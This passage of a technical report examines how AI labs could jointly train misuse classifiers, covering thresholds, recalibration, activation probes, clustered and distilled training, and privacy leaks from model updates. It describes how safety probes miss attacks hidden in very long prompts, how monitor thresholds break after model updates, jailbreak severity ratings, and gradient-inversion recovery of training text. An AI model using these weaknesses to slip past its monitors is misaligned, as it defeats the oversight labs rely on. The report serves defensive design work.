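| Above 0.8 | Misuse | Misuse | 1 |

If lab A acts on scores above 0.4 and lab B on scores above 0.6, each reproduces its own policy exactly. Their labels conflict, but both labs accept how the shared score ranks the texts.

Real reviewers are less consistent near the line, so the exact choice of threshold matters more. Suppose each lab's reviewers flag half the texts exactly at their line and 80% of those with severity 0.07 above it. A threshold of 0.4 then moves lab A's effective line from 0.5 to about 0.57, and a threshold of 0.6 moves lab B's from 0.8 to about 0.73. Thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75 would restore the original lines. At severity 0.5, for example, half of lab A's reviewers and almost none of lab B's flag the text, so its score is about 0.25.

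### What separate thresholds cannot repair

If a third lab with its line at 0.65 adopts the finished classifier, it will want to allow a text of severity 0.6 and block one of severity 0.7. Both score 0.5, so no threshold can separate them. Lab B would have the same problem if it moved its own line from 0.8 to 0.65. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes the effect of tied scores in a credit card fraud detector. Because 24 legitimate transactions shared the highest score, the detector could wrongly flag none of the legitimate transactions or 0.04% of them, but nothing in between.

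If the third lab, C, joins the training instead, the classifier can learn where it draws the line. With three equal weights, texts between 0.5 and 0.65 score 1/3, and texts between 0.65 and 0.8 score 2/3. Lab A could then use a threshold of 0.2, lab C 0.5, and lab B 0.8. But if labs A and B keep their old thresholds, lab A misses everything between 0.5 and 0.65, and lab B blocks texts between 0.65 and 0.8 that it means to allow.

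Missed rounds have a similar effect. If lab A attends every round and lab B attends a random half, lab A's effective weight rises to 0.75. Texts between the two lines then score 0.75, which is above lab B's threshold of 0.6, so lab B blocks all of them. If lab B attends every round and lab A attends a random half, these texts score 0.25, which is below lab A's threshold of 0.4, so lab A misses all of them.

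Differences in traffic are harder to handle because they can raise the score for some texts and lower it for others. Suppose lab A prohibits both a coding request and a romantic message, and lab B allows both. Lab A sees the coding request four times as often as lab B does, and lab B sees the romantic message four times as often as lab A does, so the coding request scores 0.8 and the romantic message 0.2. Lab B's threshold of 0.6 then blocks the coding request, which it allows, and lab A's threshold of 0.4 misses the romantic message, which it prohibits. Thresholds of 0.1 for lab A and 0.9 for lab B would work in theory but leave little room for error. If the two texts belong to categories with separate outputs, each lab can set a different threshold for each category.

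Labs may also move their lines at different times. Suppose both labs start at 0.8, lab A moves to 0.5 in March, and lab B follows in June. If each lab also corrects its old labels, the score of a text with severity 0.6 rises from 0 to 0.5 in March and to 1 in June. A threshold of 0.4 would suit lab B before March and after June, but between those dates it would block texts that lab B still allows. *Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift* (Jothimurugesan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) argues that no single model can perform well for everyone during such a transition. The paper's method gives participants a new model when their losses rise sharply. It averaged 93% accuracy, compared with 90% for the best earlier methods and 94% for an ideal method that knew when each participant's data would change. Labs could come close to that ideal by announcing policy changes in advance.

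The shared score fails for both labs when they rank cases in opposite orders. Suppose lab A prohibits a friendly sentence because it contains a slur but allows an insult that doesn't, while lab B makes the opposite decisions. Both texts score 0.5, so any threshold blocks both or neither.

Existing systems disagree in ways that could produce such labels. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent Detecting Hate Speech*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation endpoint treated slurs as harmful even in positive sentences, while other systems seemed to rely on the overall sentiment. The underlying study, *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025), tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. On hateful sentences about "woke people", OpenAI's endpoint averaged 0.417 and Google's Perspective API averaged 0.508. On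 sentences about Christians, the averages were 0.814 and 0.588. OpenAI's endpoint was therefore more lenient than Perspective for the first group and stricter for the second. If two labs labelled their data with systems like these, adding a constant to one lab's scores would not bring the two sets of labels into agreement.

Guo, Tang and Lin (2024) conclude in *FedRC* that participants who label the same input differently need separate models. They propose grouping participants by how they label, regardless of their traffic. In a federation of six labs, however, a group might contain only one lab, which would then train alone.

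### FedMod: different lines on 50 servers

*Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (Bin Zia, Raman and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when members of a federation have different moderation standards. Its system, FedMod, is for Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers whose administrators each set their own rules. The researchers collected 219,577 public posts from 50 servers and counted a post as harmful if the Perspective API scored it above 0.5 for any of six attributes, such as insult or threat.

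Each of the 50 servers trained a 172-million-parameter language model on 128 labelled posts, in eight steps of 16 posts each. After each step, it averaged its parameters with those of two other servers, chosen because their trending hashtags resembled its own. There was no central server, so the servers did not all end up with the same model.

FedMod outperformed training alone in all three tasks. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, such as harmful and harmless. The gains are relative.

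| Task | Training alone | FedMod | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 0.63 | 0.71 | 12.69% |
| Posts by bots | 0.69 | 0.73 | 5.79% |
| Content warnings | 0.53 | 0.58 | 9.43% |

Collaboration helped most when examples were scarce. Using ten partners instead of two raised macro-F1 for harmful posts by 4.22% when each server had 128 labelled posts, but by 19.60% when each had 16. When all servers raised the cut-off for harmful posts from 0.5 to 0.8, the share of posts counted as harmful fell from 7.48% to 2.71%, and FedMod's gain over training alone rose to 21.81%. AI labs have far more data than these servers, so they would probably gain most in rare categories.

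Bin Zia and colleagues then gave a random half of the servers the 0.8 cut-off and left the others at 0.5. Macro-F1 among the servers that kept 0.5 fell by only 2.73%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.37).

This result is encouraging, but the test was mild. Only 4.77% of posts fell between the two cut-offs, so the servers still agreed on about 95% of labels. Of the servers that kept 0.5, 32% had no partner with the higher cut-off. If those servers lost nothing, the others lost about 4% on average. The comparison leaves out the more lenient servers, which might have started flagging posts they meant to allow. Because the Perspective API supplied all the labels, every server ranked posts in the same order.

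A harsher test swapped the harmful and harmless labels at some servers. When a quarter of the servers had swapped labels, macro-F1 at the others fell by 8.21% but was still 4.68% higher than if they had trained alone. When half had swapped labels, FedMod performed worse than training alone.

The averaging formula may explain this. Each server averages its own model with those of two partners. If one partner has reversed labels, a clearly harmful post should still score about 2/3, but if both do, it should score about 1/3, below the usual threshold of 0.5. If partners were chosen at random, about 6% of the unchanged servers would have two reversed partners when a quarter of all servers are reversed, and about 25% when half are. FedMod chose partners by hashtag, so the real shares may have differed.

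Random labelling errors did much less damage. When Bin Zia and colleagues reversed a random quarter of each server's labels, FedMod still beat servers training alone by 14.54%. Random errors differ between servers, so they partly cancel in the average, whereas a server with an opposite policy pushes every score in the wrong direction.

Bin Zia and colleagues call complete opposition deliberately unrealistic. Labs are more likely to agree on most texts and rank a few kinds in opposite orders, but FedMod did not test that case. It also did not report what would happen if each server chose its own threshold for the shared score, the remedy that works for labs A and B.

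### Why each lab must set its own threshold

Even labs with identical policies may need different thresholds if their base rates differ. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of benign conversations at two labs, each with ten million conversations. Precision is the share of flags that are correct.

| Base rate | Misuse caught | Benign conversations flagged | Precision |
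|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,000 | 9,990 | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |

The first lab might reasonably send every flag to a reviewer. If the second lab did the same, its reviewers would read about 112 conversations for each real case of misuse, and if it blocked flagged users automatically, almost all of them would be innocent. To match the first lab's precision, the second would have to cut its false positive rate to 0.001% while still catching 90% of misuse.

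If a lab wants to read the score as a probability, it also has to correct for its own base rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a correction that shifts the log-odds, log(*s*/(1 − *s*)). With *π* as the base rate in the training data and *π*<sub>k</sub> as the base rate at lab *k*, the corrected score *s*<sub>k</sub> satisfies

log(*s*<sub>k</sub>/(1 − *s*<sub>k</sub>)) = log(*s*/(1 − *s*)) + log(*π*<sub>k</sub>/(1 − *π*<sub>k</sub>)) − log(*π*/(1 − *π*))

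If the two labs in the table train together with equal weights, the base rate of misuse in the training data is about 1 in 2,000. A text with a shared score of 0.5 then has a corrected score of 0.66 at the first lab and 0.02 at the second. The correction assumes that misuse looks the same at both labs, that benign conversations do too, and that only the rate of misuse differs. It also keeps texts in the same order, so it cannot be used to settle a disagreement about which texts are worse.

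The server could instead adjust the weight it gives each lab. In *Overcoming label shift with target-aware federated learning*, Listo Zec, Breitholtz and Johansson (2025) choose the averaging weights so that the mix of labels in training matches the mix where the model will run. This suits a federation with a single target. For a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the first lab would get a weight of 1/11 and the second 10/11, but the resulting mix would match neither lab's own traffic. Separate thresholds let both labs use the same model.

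In medical imaging, *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) found that thresholds tuned on development data did not carry over when the frequency of a disease changed. F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1, differed from those on the development data by up to 0.46, and by up to 0.35 even after the scores were recalibrated. So a lab should choose its threshold on its own traffic rather than copy another lab's, even after correcting the scores for its base rate.

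### Why each new version needs recalibration

Even a small rise in scores between versions can multiply false flags. Suppose the log-odds scores of benign conversations follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5, and a lab sets its threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, so that 0.1% of benign conversations exceed it. If a new version raises every score by 0.5, a third of a standard deviation, without changing how conversations rank, the old threshold is only 2.76 standard deviations above the new mean, and about 0.29% of benign conversations exceed it. A lab with a million benign conversations a day would go from 1,000 false flags a day to about 2,900.

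A new member, a missed round or another lab's policy change could cause such a shift in a federation. Similar shifts happen with classifiers that one company controls. OpenAI tells developers that policies based on its moderation scores "may need recalibration over time" because it plans to keep upgrading the model. In one past upgrade, OpenAI deliberately changed what the scores meant. According to *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, it calibrated the new scores to reflect how likely a text was to belong to a category.

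The simplest remedy is to fix a false positive budget, the share of benign conversations that a lab is willing to flag, and to find a new threshold for each version. Berlin, who works at the technology company Cisco, recommends this for security classifiers because benign traffic is plentiful and changes slowly, while attacks are rare and change fast. For a budget of 0.1%, a lab could proceed as follows:

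1. It draws a random sample of 64,000 recent benign conversations.
2. It scores them with the new version.
3. It sets the threshold so that the 64 highest scores exceed it.
4. It switches to the new version and the new threshold at the same moment.

The sample size comes from Berlin's rule *n* ≈ 4/(*r*²*p*), where *p* is the budget and *r* is the acceptable relative error. For a budget of 0.1% and a relative error of 25%, the rule gives 64,000 benign conversations, and the true false positive rate should be between about 0.075% and 0.125%. A budget of 0.01% with the same relative error needs 640,000. Labs that want more certainty of staying within the budget can use Neyman–Pearson classification, which Berlin also discusses, to keep the chance of exceeding it below a chosen limit. If a lab sets the threshold so that only about 50 of the 64,000 conversations exceed it, the chance that the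 true rate is above 0.1% is about 5%.

A lab's logs contain some misuse, which can distort the calibration. If 1 in 1,000 conversations in the sample is unnoticed misuse and the classifier gives 90% of it very high scores, 58 of the 64 conversations above the threshold are misuse. The lab would think its false positive rate was 0.1% when it was really about 0.01%, and it would miss more misuse than necessary. Reviewers can prevent this by reading down from the highest score until they have found 64 benign conversations, which in this example means reading only about 120.

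Berlin's own method calibrates the whole range of scores to a fixed scale on which 0.3 always means a false positive rate of 1%, 0.5 means 0.1% and 0.7 means 0.01%. A lab can then keep its thresholds for blocking, review and logging from one version to the next. On 139,315 legitimate card transactions that were not used for the calibration, the actual rates were within 2.3% of the target for targets from 10% down to 0.1%, and within 7.2% for a target of 0.01%.

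Local calibration also reduces the errors that arise when labs draw the line in different places. Suppose lab A counts as misuse 1% of the conversations that lab B allows. With a false-positive budget of 0.1%, lab B has to set its threshold above the score of those conversations, whether that score is 0.5 or, after lab B has missed some rounds, 0.75. Lab A can keep its threshold below that score. But local calibration does not help a third lab that needs to separate texts with the same score, or labs that rank texts in opposite orders.

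A lab should check its threshold regularly even when the classifier hasn't been updated, because the false positive rate changes when its users' ordinary behaviour does. Precision also changes with the base rate of misuse. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026) recommends calibrating a shared detector separately for each organisation and repeating this monthly. At one organisation, a measure of the detector's errors rose from 0.268 to 0.493 over three months, while the share of threats fell from 80.5% to 55.5%.

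### Labelling severity instead of misuse

Labs could avoid tied scores by labelling how severe a text is and setting their thresholds afterwards. If labs A and B both gave a text a severity of 0.6, the shared score would be 0.6 regardless of which lab took part in more training rounds. A third lab could set its threshold at 0.65, and any lab could change its policy without retraining the classifier.

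*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of labels. Its benchmark has 2,000 prompts and 2,000 model responses, each assigned to one of five tiers: benign, low, moderate, high or extreme. A strict policy allows only the benign tier, a moderate one also allows the low tier, and a loose one allows all but the high and extreme tiers.

Existing classifiers did worse under some policies than others, even when Ding and colleagues tuned a separate threshold for each. On prompts, Qwen3Guard's F1 score fell from 83.0 under the strict policy to 67.1 under the loose one, and WildGuard's fell from 78.8 to 59.2. Part of this drop occurs because half of the benchmark's texts violate the strict policy but only a quarter violate the loose one. If a classifier caught 90% of violations and wrongly flagged 10% of other texts under both policies, its F1 score would still fall from 90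 to 82.

Comparing models trained in different ways is more informative, since all of them were tested on the same three policies. Training on yes/no labels, with a threshold tuned for each policy, gave an average F1 score of 64.3 on prompts. Replacing those labels with random numbers, high for "unsafe" and low for "safe", gave 64.6, so a continuous score alone is not enough. F1 rose to 77.9 when Ding and colleagues used scores from 0 to 100 that a language model had assigned under written severity rules, adjusted to agree with the original yes/no labels. Reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate scores and categories raised it to 81.8.

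Labs have no ready-made common severity scale for conversations. Ding and colleagues describe their tiers as a tool for evaluation, not universal standards. The language model that agreed best with human annotators chose the same label for 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of responses, while GPT-5 did so for only about half. Agreement was better on the order of severity, where the best model's scores had a rank correlation with the human tiers of 0.83 for prompts and 0.81 for responses (1 would mean identical order). Labs may therefore find it easier to agree on which of two texts is worse than on a severity level for each.

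A shared written policy would not remove all disagreement either. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave several models the same rules. The models usually chose the same label, but when one labeled a post rude and another labeled it safe, human annotators agreed on which decision was better in only 40% of cases.

Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers distinguish four levels: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Other labs could borrow these levels, but the right level depends partly on circumstances outside the text. Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful high-risk requests differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A lab that verifies security professionals could therefore allow a request that another lab blocks, even if both rated it equally severe.

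Anthropic has also drafted a five-level scale for rating jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the partners in this work. The scale rates how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. These ratings describe a technique for getting past safeguards, so they cannot be used directly as labels for conversations.

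The draft does show why severity labels would need dates. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw made public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe if no other tool could find the flaw at the time, but it rates zero today because every scanner detects it. If labs judged conversations this way, an old label could be wrong even if neither the text nor the policy had changed. Labs would have to relabel such examples together, or the shared classifier would again average two different lines.

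## Alternatives to averaging whole models

Much of the trouble with categories, thresholds and missed rounds comes from combining several labs' judgements in one set of parameters. Labs can also cooperate by sharing part of a model, its predictions, or examples of misuse. These options are practical because some classifiers that labs already run use the internal states of the lab's own language model as input, and averaging the parameters of such classifiers gives meaningless results.

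### How labs build their classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally while processing text). When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final log-odds score is 0.55 times the probe's plus 0.45 times the second classifier's. In a December 2025 trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

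Probes are attractive because the guarded model has already done nearly all the computation they need. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of one). Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion operations per token.

Google uses probes too. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings shaped the probes Google deployed. In the two-stage version, the probe clears prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores, and leaves the uncertain ones, about 8%, to a language model with a written prompt. Probes can be fragile. One that was trained on short prompts and averaged its evidence over the whole text missed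 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, while a design that looked for the most suspicious short stretch missed 3%.

According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content about biology or self-harm, then reviews that content with an internal reasoning model called Safety Reasoner.

### Why labs cannot average their probes

A simple probe computes *s* = *σ*(*w* · *h*(*x*) + *b*), where *h*(*x*) is the list of activations for text *x*, and *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The weights *w* are meaningful only for the model that produced *h*.

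Suppose each lab's model has two activations. In lab A's model, the first is 1 when a user asks for malware, and the second is 1 when the text is in French. In lab B's model, the order is reversed. Lab A's probe has weights (4, 0) and lab B's has weights (0, 4). Both have *b* = −2. Each probe scores an English request for malware at 0.88 and a French recipe at 0.12. The average probe has weights (2, 2) and scores both texts at 0.5.

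Real models also differ in how many activations they have, which leaves the average undefined. Equal size doesn't help, though. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and depth, and the probes did no better than chance.

Translating between models' activations allows a probe trained on one model to be used on another. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fits a linear map from one model's activations to another's on neutral text. Rival labs would have to exchange activations to fit this map, which would expose the internals of their most valuable products. Bakker and Louizos instead describe each text by how far its activations lie from those of 600 fixed "anchor" prompts, so that every model produces 600 comparable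 numbers. On two safety datasets, probes moved this way had AUCs of 0.864 and 0.836 (0.5 is guessing), compared with 0.949 and 0.875 for anchored probes trained on the target model. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model outside the original test group, the moved probes' AUCs were only 0.575 and 0.669.

Probes transfer better between models in the same family. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes kept similar accuracy when moved from a base model to versions derived from it. However, Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that fine-tuning a model frequently made its probes unreliable. A probe's threshold can also fail even when the probe still ranks texts well. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of benign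 prompts and then updated the underlying model. The share of benign prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and rose from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst case, although AUC never changed by more than 0.0058.

FedAvg therefore needs a separate classifier, such as a fine-tuned open language model, with every lab running the same version. It would take text as input, so it would work on replies from any lab's model. A lab could reduce the cost by running the shared classifier only on conversations that its own probe escalates, but the classifier would then miss any misuse that the probe let through. If the probe escalates 30% of a new kind of scam, the shared classifier can catch at most 30% of it at that lab, however well the other labs have trained it.

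The lab can narrow this gap by training its probe on the shared classifier's scores. Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on another classifier's scores, and it did about as well as one trained on the original labels. Bakker and Louizos used the verdicts of Meta's Llama Guard 3 to train ordinary probes on six different models, with average AUCs of 0.965 and 0.886 on the two datasets. Although labs can't average their probes, they can therefore use one shared classifier to train all of them.

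### A shared encoder with private final layers

If the labs do adopt a common model, they can share its encoder, which produces the features *h*(*x*), and each keep a private final layer that turns those features into a score:

*s*<sub>k</sub>(*x*) = *σ*(*v*<sub>k</sub> · *h*(*x*) + *c*<sub>k</sub>)

The labs send only encoder updates, which the server averages. Lab *k* trains *v*<sub>k</sub> and *c*<sub>k</sub> on its own labels and keeps both local. *Personalized Federated Learning through Global Knowledge Distillation and Local Head Adaptation* (2026) uses this design and adds a labelled dataset on the server, which the labs would have to build from public or synthetic text.

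Sharing an encoder while keeping each lab's final layer private works well when labels conflict. Suppose the encoder has a single feature *h*, which is 0 for some text that lab A labels misuse (*y* = 1) and lab B labels benign (*y* = 0). Both labs start with bias *c* = 0, so the score *s* is 0.5. The gradient of log loss with respect to *h* is (*s* − *y*)*v*, where *v* is the final layer's weight. If the labs share a final layer with *v* = 1, the gradients are −0.5 for lab A and +0.5 for lab B, so they cancel and the encoder learns nothing from the text. With private final layers, lab B can have *v* = −1, which makes its gradient −0.5 as well. The two labs then train the encoder to make the same distinction, even though they block opposite sides of it.

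The drawback is that each final layer depends on one lab's labels. *Is High Local Accuracy Enough?* (2026) points out that a local final layer is only as reliable as the examples its owner has of each class. A lab that has never labelled romance scams gets an encoder that may represent them well, but its final layer has no output that detects them. The lab must either label some scams itself or take the output from a lab that has labelled them, and the second option brings back per-category averaging.

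When a lab misses rounds, the encoder also moves towards the labs that take part, as in FedAvg, and the absent lab is left with a final layer fitted to an older encoder. Shire and Kim measured this situation, a fixed linear classifier on top of a changed model. The lab should keep running its old encoder until it has refitted the final layer to the new one and reset its threshold.

### Groups of labs that label alike

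Clustered federated learning gives up on a single model and trains one for each group of similar participants. FedRC, the method by which Guo and colleagues group participants according to how they label, finds the groups during training:

1. The server sends every participant all the group models.
2. For each labelled example, the participant computes *P*(*y* | *x*)/*P*(*y*) under each model. This is the probability the model gives to the correct label, divided by how common that label is in the group.
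3. The example counts more in training the models for which this ratio is high. The participant's membership in each group is the average over its examples.
4. The participant returns all the models, and the server averages each one separately.

Dividing by *P*(*y*) keeps a participant with an unusual amount of misuse from looking like one with unusual rules. Guo and colleagues tested this method, FedRC, on CIFAR-10 images with 300 participants and three conflicting ways of labelling. On new, balanced data, FedRC was 63.8% accurate, compared with 30.5% for FedAvg. An earlier method, FedSoft, reached 83.1% on the participants' own data but only 22.0% on the balanced data, because it had fitted each participant's mix of images too closely.

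Grouping has serious drawbacks with only six labs. Even three groups of two would expose each lab's updates to its partner, and a lab whose partner left would have to train alone. Grouping also works better when labs agree or disagree on whole policies than when they agree on only some categories. Two labs may agree about malware but disagree about sexual role-play, so they might need a different grouping for each category.

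Labs could skip the automatic search. Six labs, for example, could each label the same 1,000 public prompts and directly compare the labels for all 15 pairs of labs. This would be safer than inferring a new member's group from its traffic, as FLUX (Fenoglio, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) does for participants without labels. FLUX participants send the server compact descriptions of their data, but an unlabelled newcomer's description covers only its texts. A lab whose users resemble those of an existing group but whose rules differ could therefore be put in the wrong group. *From Classifier Heads to Encoder Prototypes* (2026) combines grouping with private final layers, and uses the similarity of those layers to decide which mixture of encoders each participant receives. Labs would presumably have to disclose the layers or something computed from them, which would reveal a good deal about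 their policies.

A single model can sometimes replace separate models for each group if its input indicates whose rules to apply. Brännvall (2026), in *Client-Conditional Federated Learning via Local Training Data Statistics*, gave an image classifier 32 extra numbers summarising each participant's data and labels. With two conflicting labellings of CIFAR-10, FedAvg was 40.8% accurate, separate models for the two true groups reached 79.5%, and the single model with the extra numbers reached 80.8%. Brännvall trained that model on pooled data, so the result doesn't include the effects of client drift or missed rounds.

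### Predictions on common prompts

Federated distillation exchanges a classifier's outputs instead of its parameters. Ye, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, a survey, note that ordinary averaging is impossible when participants design their own models, and list this kind of knowledge transfer among the remedies. Labs could do it as follows:

1. They agree on a set of public or synthetic prompts.
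2. Each lab scores every prompt with its own classifier, leaving blank any category it does not label.
3. The server averages the scores for each prompt and category.
4. Each lab trains its own classifier, of whatever design, on these averages as well as on its own data.

Scores for 100,000 prompts in 15 categories take up about 3 megabytes at two bytes per score, compared with 2 gigabytes for an update to a classifier with a billion parameters.

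Distillation also removes the effect of traffic on scores, the factor *r*<sub>k</sub>(*x*) in the averaging formula. Every lab scores every prompt once, so the average is Σ *p*<sub>k</sub>*s*<sub>k</sub>(*x*). In the earlier example of a coding request and a romantic message that only lab A prohibits, differences in traffic gave shared scores of 0.8 and 0.2. With distillation both score 0.5, provided each lab's classifier is accurate on text that is rare in that lab's traffic. Thresholds of 0.4 for lab A and 0.6 for lab B then work again.

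Stored predictions also stay useful longer than stored updates, because a lab's old score for a prompt still shows how that lab would treat the prompt. If a lab is absent or leaves, the others can keep using its scores until its policy changes, but they will not have its scores for new prompts.

The weak point is the set of common prompts, because a new jailbreak that appears only in one lab's logs won't resemble any of them. Other labs won't learn about it unless that lab writes a similar prompt and adds it to the set. Sharing individual scores also lets a rival see how a lab judges every prompt in the set and train a close copy of its classifier. If the server publishes only averages, they reveal less, but conflicting labels produce middling scores and a lab can no longer choose to learn only from labs that share its rules.

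### Classifiers that read the policy

An ordinary classifier has to infer the policy behind its labels from examples. A policy-reading classifier takes the policy as a second input, *s* = *f*<sub>w</sub>(*x*, policy). Two labs can then label the same text differently without contradicting each other, because the inputs differ. When a lab changes its rules, it edits the policy document without retraining the classifier.

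OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, in October 2025. Any lab can download them and use them with its own policy without disclosing it. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives the share of texts that a model judged correctly under every one of several policies applied at once. This was 46.3% for the larger model and 52.2% for OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner. Accuracy on each policy is higher. With five policies and independent errors, 46.3% would mean about 86% on each. Current models probably do better.

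OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, and that running it on all content takes a lot of computing power. In some recent launches, safety reasoning had used up to 16% of total computing power. A policy also omits much of what reviewers know. For example, it may prohibit romance scams without describing the opening messages scammers currently use.

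Joint training could supply that knowledge. Each lab would train the shared model on its own conversations, labels and policy, and FedAvg would combine the updates. Roblox, the games platform, has tried something similar with data in one place. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on more than 384,000 public and synthetic examples. The team kept each dataset's own categories and definitions and treated each category as a separate task, which avoided the mass relabelling that a common list requires. For labs, this design would still have FedAvg's problems with drift and attendance. It would also work only if the written policies state how the labs disagree. If two labs have the same written rule but their reviewers apply it differently, the model again learns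 the average of their decisions.

### Exchanging examples

The simplest alternative is for labs to share examples of misuse and train their classifiers separately. A lab that discovers a new kind of misuse writes synthetic examples of it, or takes them from red-teaming (tests in which people deliberately attack a model), and sends them to the other labs. Each recipient labels the examples under its own policy and adds them to its training data. Labs already exchange jailbreaks through the Frontier Model Forum, so the main change would be sharing examples faster and in larger numbers.

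Deployed classifiers already rely on this kind of data. Anthropic trained the classifiers described above on synthetic conversations based on written rules. Kramár and colleagues used attack prompts selected by cybersecurity experts and synthetic conversations that turn malicious over several messages. They used their user traffic, with personal details removed, as harmless examples. Each lab has plenty of harmless traffic of its own, so it most needs examples of misuse from other labs, which those labs could write out.

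Relabelling is manageable. If six labs each send 1,000 examples a month, every lab receives 5,000. If automated judges disagree as often as Mo and colleagues found, people would have to label about 1,900 of them.

However, examples cover only misuse that a lab has noticed and can imitate, and some are dangerous to share. A realistic conversation about making a pathogen more transmissible is hard to send safely to five companies. A new jailbreak may still work on the sender's own model.

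| Method | Absent labs | Different label sets | Conflicting labels | What a lab gives away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private final layers | Encoder moves towards labs that attend | Handled, but a lab gains no new categories | Handled | Encoder updates |
| Groups | Worse than FedAvg, because groups are small | Not handled without a masked loss | Handled between groups | Model updates and whose rules it shares |
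| Distillation | Old scores remain usable | Handled by leaving blanks | Averaged, unless labs see one another's scores | Its verdicts on the common prompts |
| Policy reading, finished model | No effect | Handled | Handled if the policies state the difference | Nothing |
| Policy reading, joint training | Same as FedAvg | Handled | Handled if the policies state the difference | Model updates |
| Exchanging examples | Old examples remain usable | Handled by relabelling | Handled by relabelling | The examples and what it is investigating |

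### What joint training adds

Joint training can use information that shared examples leave out. Before a lab can send an example, someone has to recognise that it matters, identify what is typical of it and write a convincing imitation. Joint training uses every labelled conversation, including those that share a pattern nobody has described. Cunningham and colleagues themselves suggest that data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers. Joint training can also draw on conversations too dangerous or too personal to rewrite for a rival. It can also help when a company's own data is not enough. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026) proposes federated training for companies that run teams of AI agents, on the grounds that detectors trained alone or borrowed from others fail in that setting.

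However, more data does not always improve a classifier. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on about a quarter of their examples and found that adding the rest didn't improve it. Other labs can offer variety, and a few hundred well-chosen examples of a new attack may provide most of it. A lab can also read a shared example and correct its label or discard it, which it cannot do with one conversation's contribution to an averaged model. And it can use the example to train every classifier it runs, including its probe, whereas a federated update improves only the shared model.

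Exchanging examples between labs might bring the same gains as joint training, so a fair test would give each lab three classifiers: one trained on its own data, one trained on its own data plus exchanged examples, and one trained jointly. Each lab would test all three on its later traffic, and the difference between the second and third would measure the benefit of joint training over exchanging examples. That benefit is probably small for jailbreaks, which are easy to copy and send. It could be larger for fraud and manipulation, where the signs are spread over many ordinary-looking messages and an investigator might struggle to write a realistic example.

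## What updates reveal and how a bad update is caught

Joint training keeps conversations inside each lab, but researchers have repeatedly reconstructed training text from model updates. Labs can hide their updates from one another, though this makes a faulty or malicious update harder to notice.

### How an attacker recovers text

An attacker who has the shared model and one lab's update usually starts with random input, computes the gradient it would produce, and keeps adjusting the input until that gradient matches the lab's. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) describes this as minimising the distance between the gradients. With text, the attacker adjusts the vectors that represent words inside the model, then replaces each vector with the nearest real word.

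If the labs train only a last layer on fixed features from a language model, the leak is simpler. A conversation's features *h*(*x*) are called its embedding. For one conversation with score *s* and label *y*, the gradient is (*s* − *y*)*h*(*x*) for the layer's weights and *s* − *y* for its bias, so dividing the first by the second gives the embedding exactly.

Attackers can often turn an embedding back into text. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained one model to guess a text from its embedding and a second to correct the guess by comparing its embedding with the original one. Using an OpenAI embedding model and instructions of 60 to 80 characters, they recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. A 2023 experiment they cite recovered 92% of 32-token texts. An attacker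 could not recover a conversation of several thousand words word for word from one embedding, but might recover its topic and some details.

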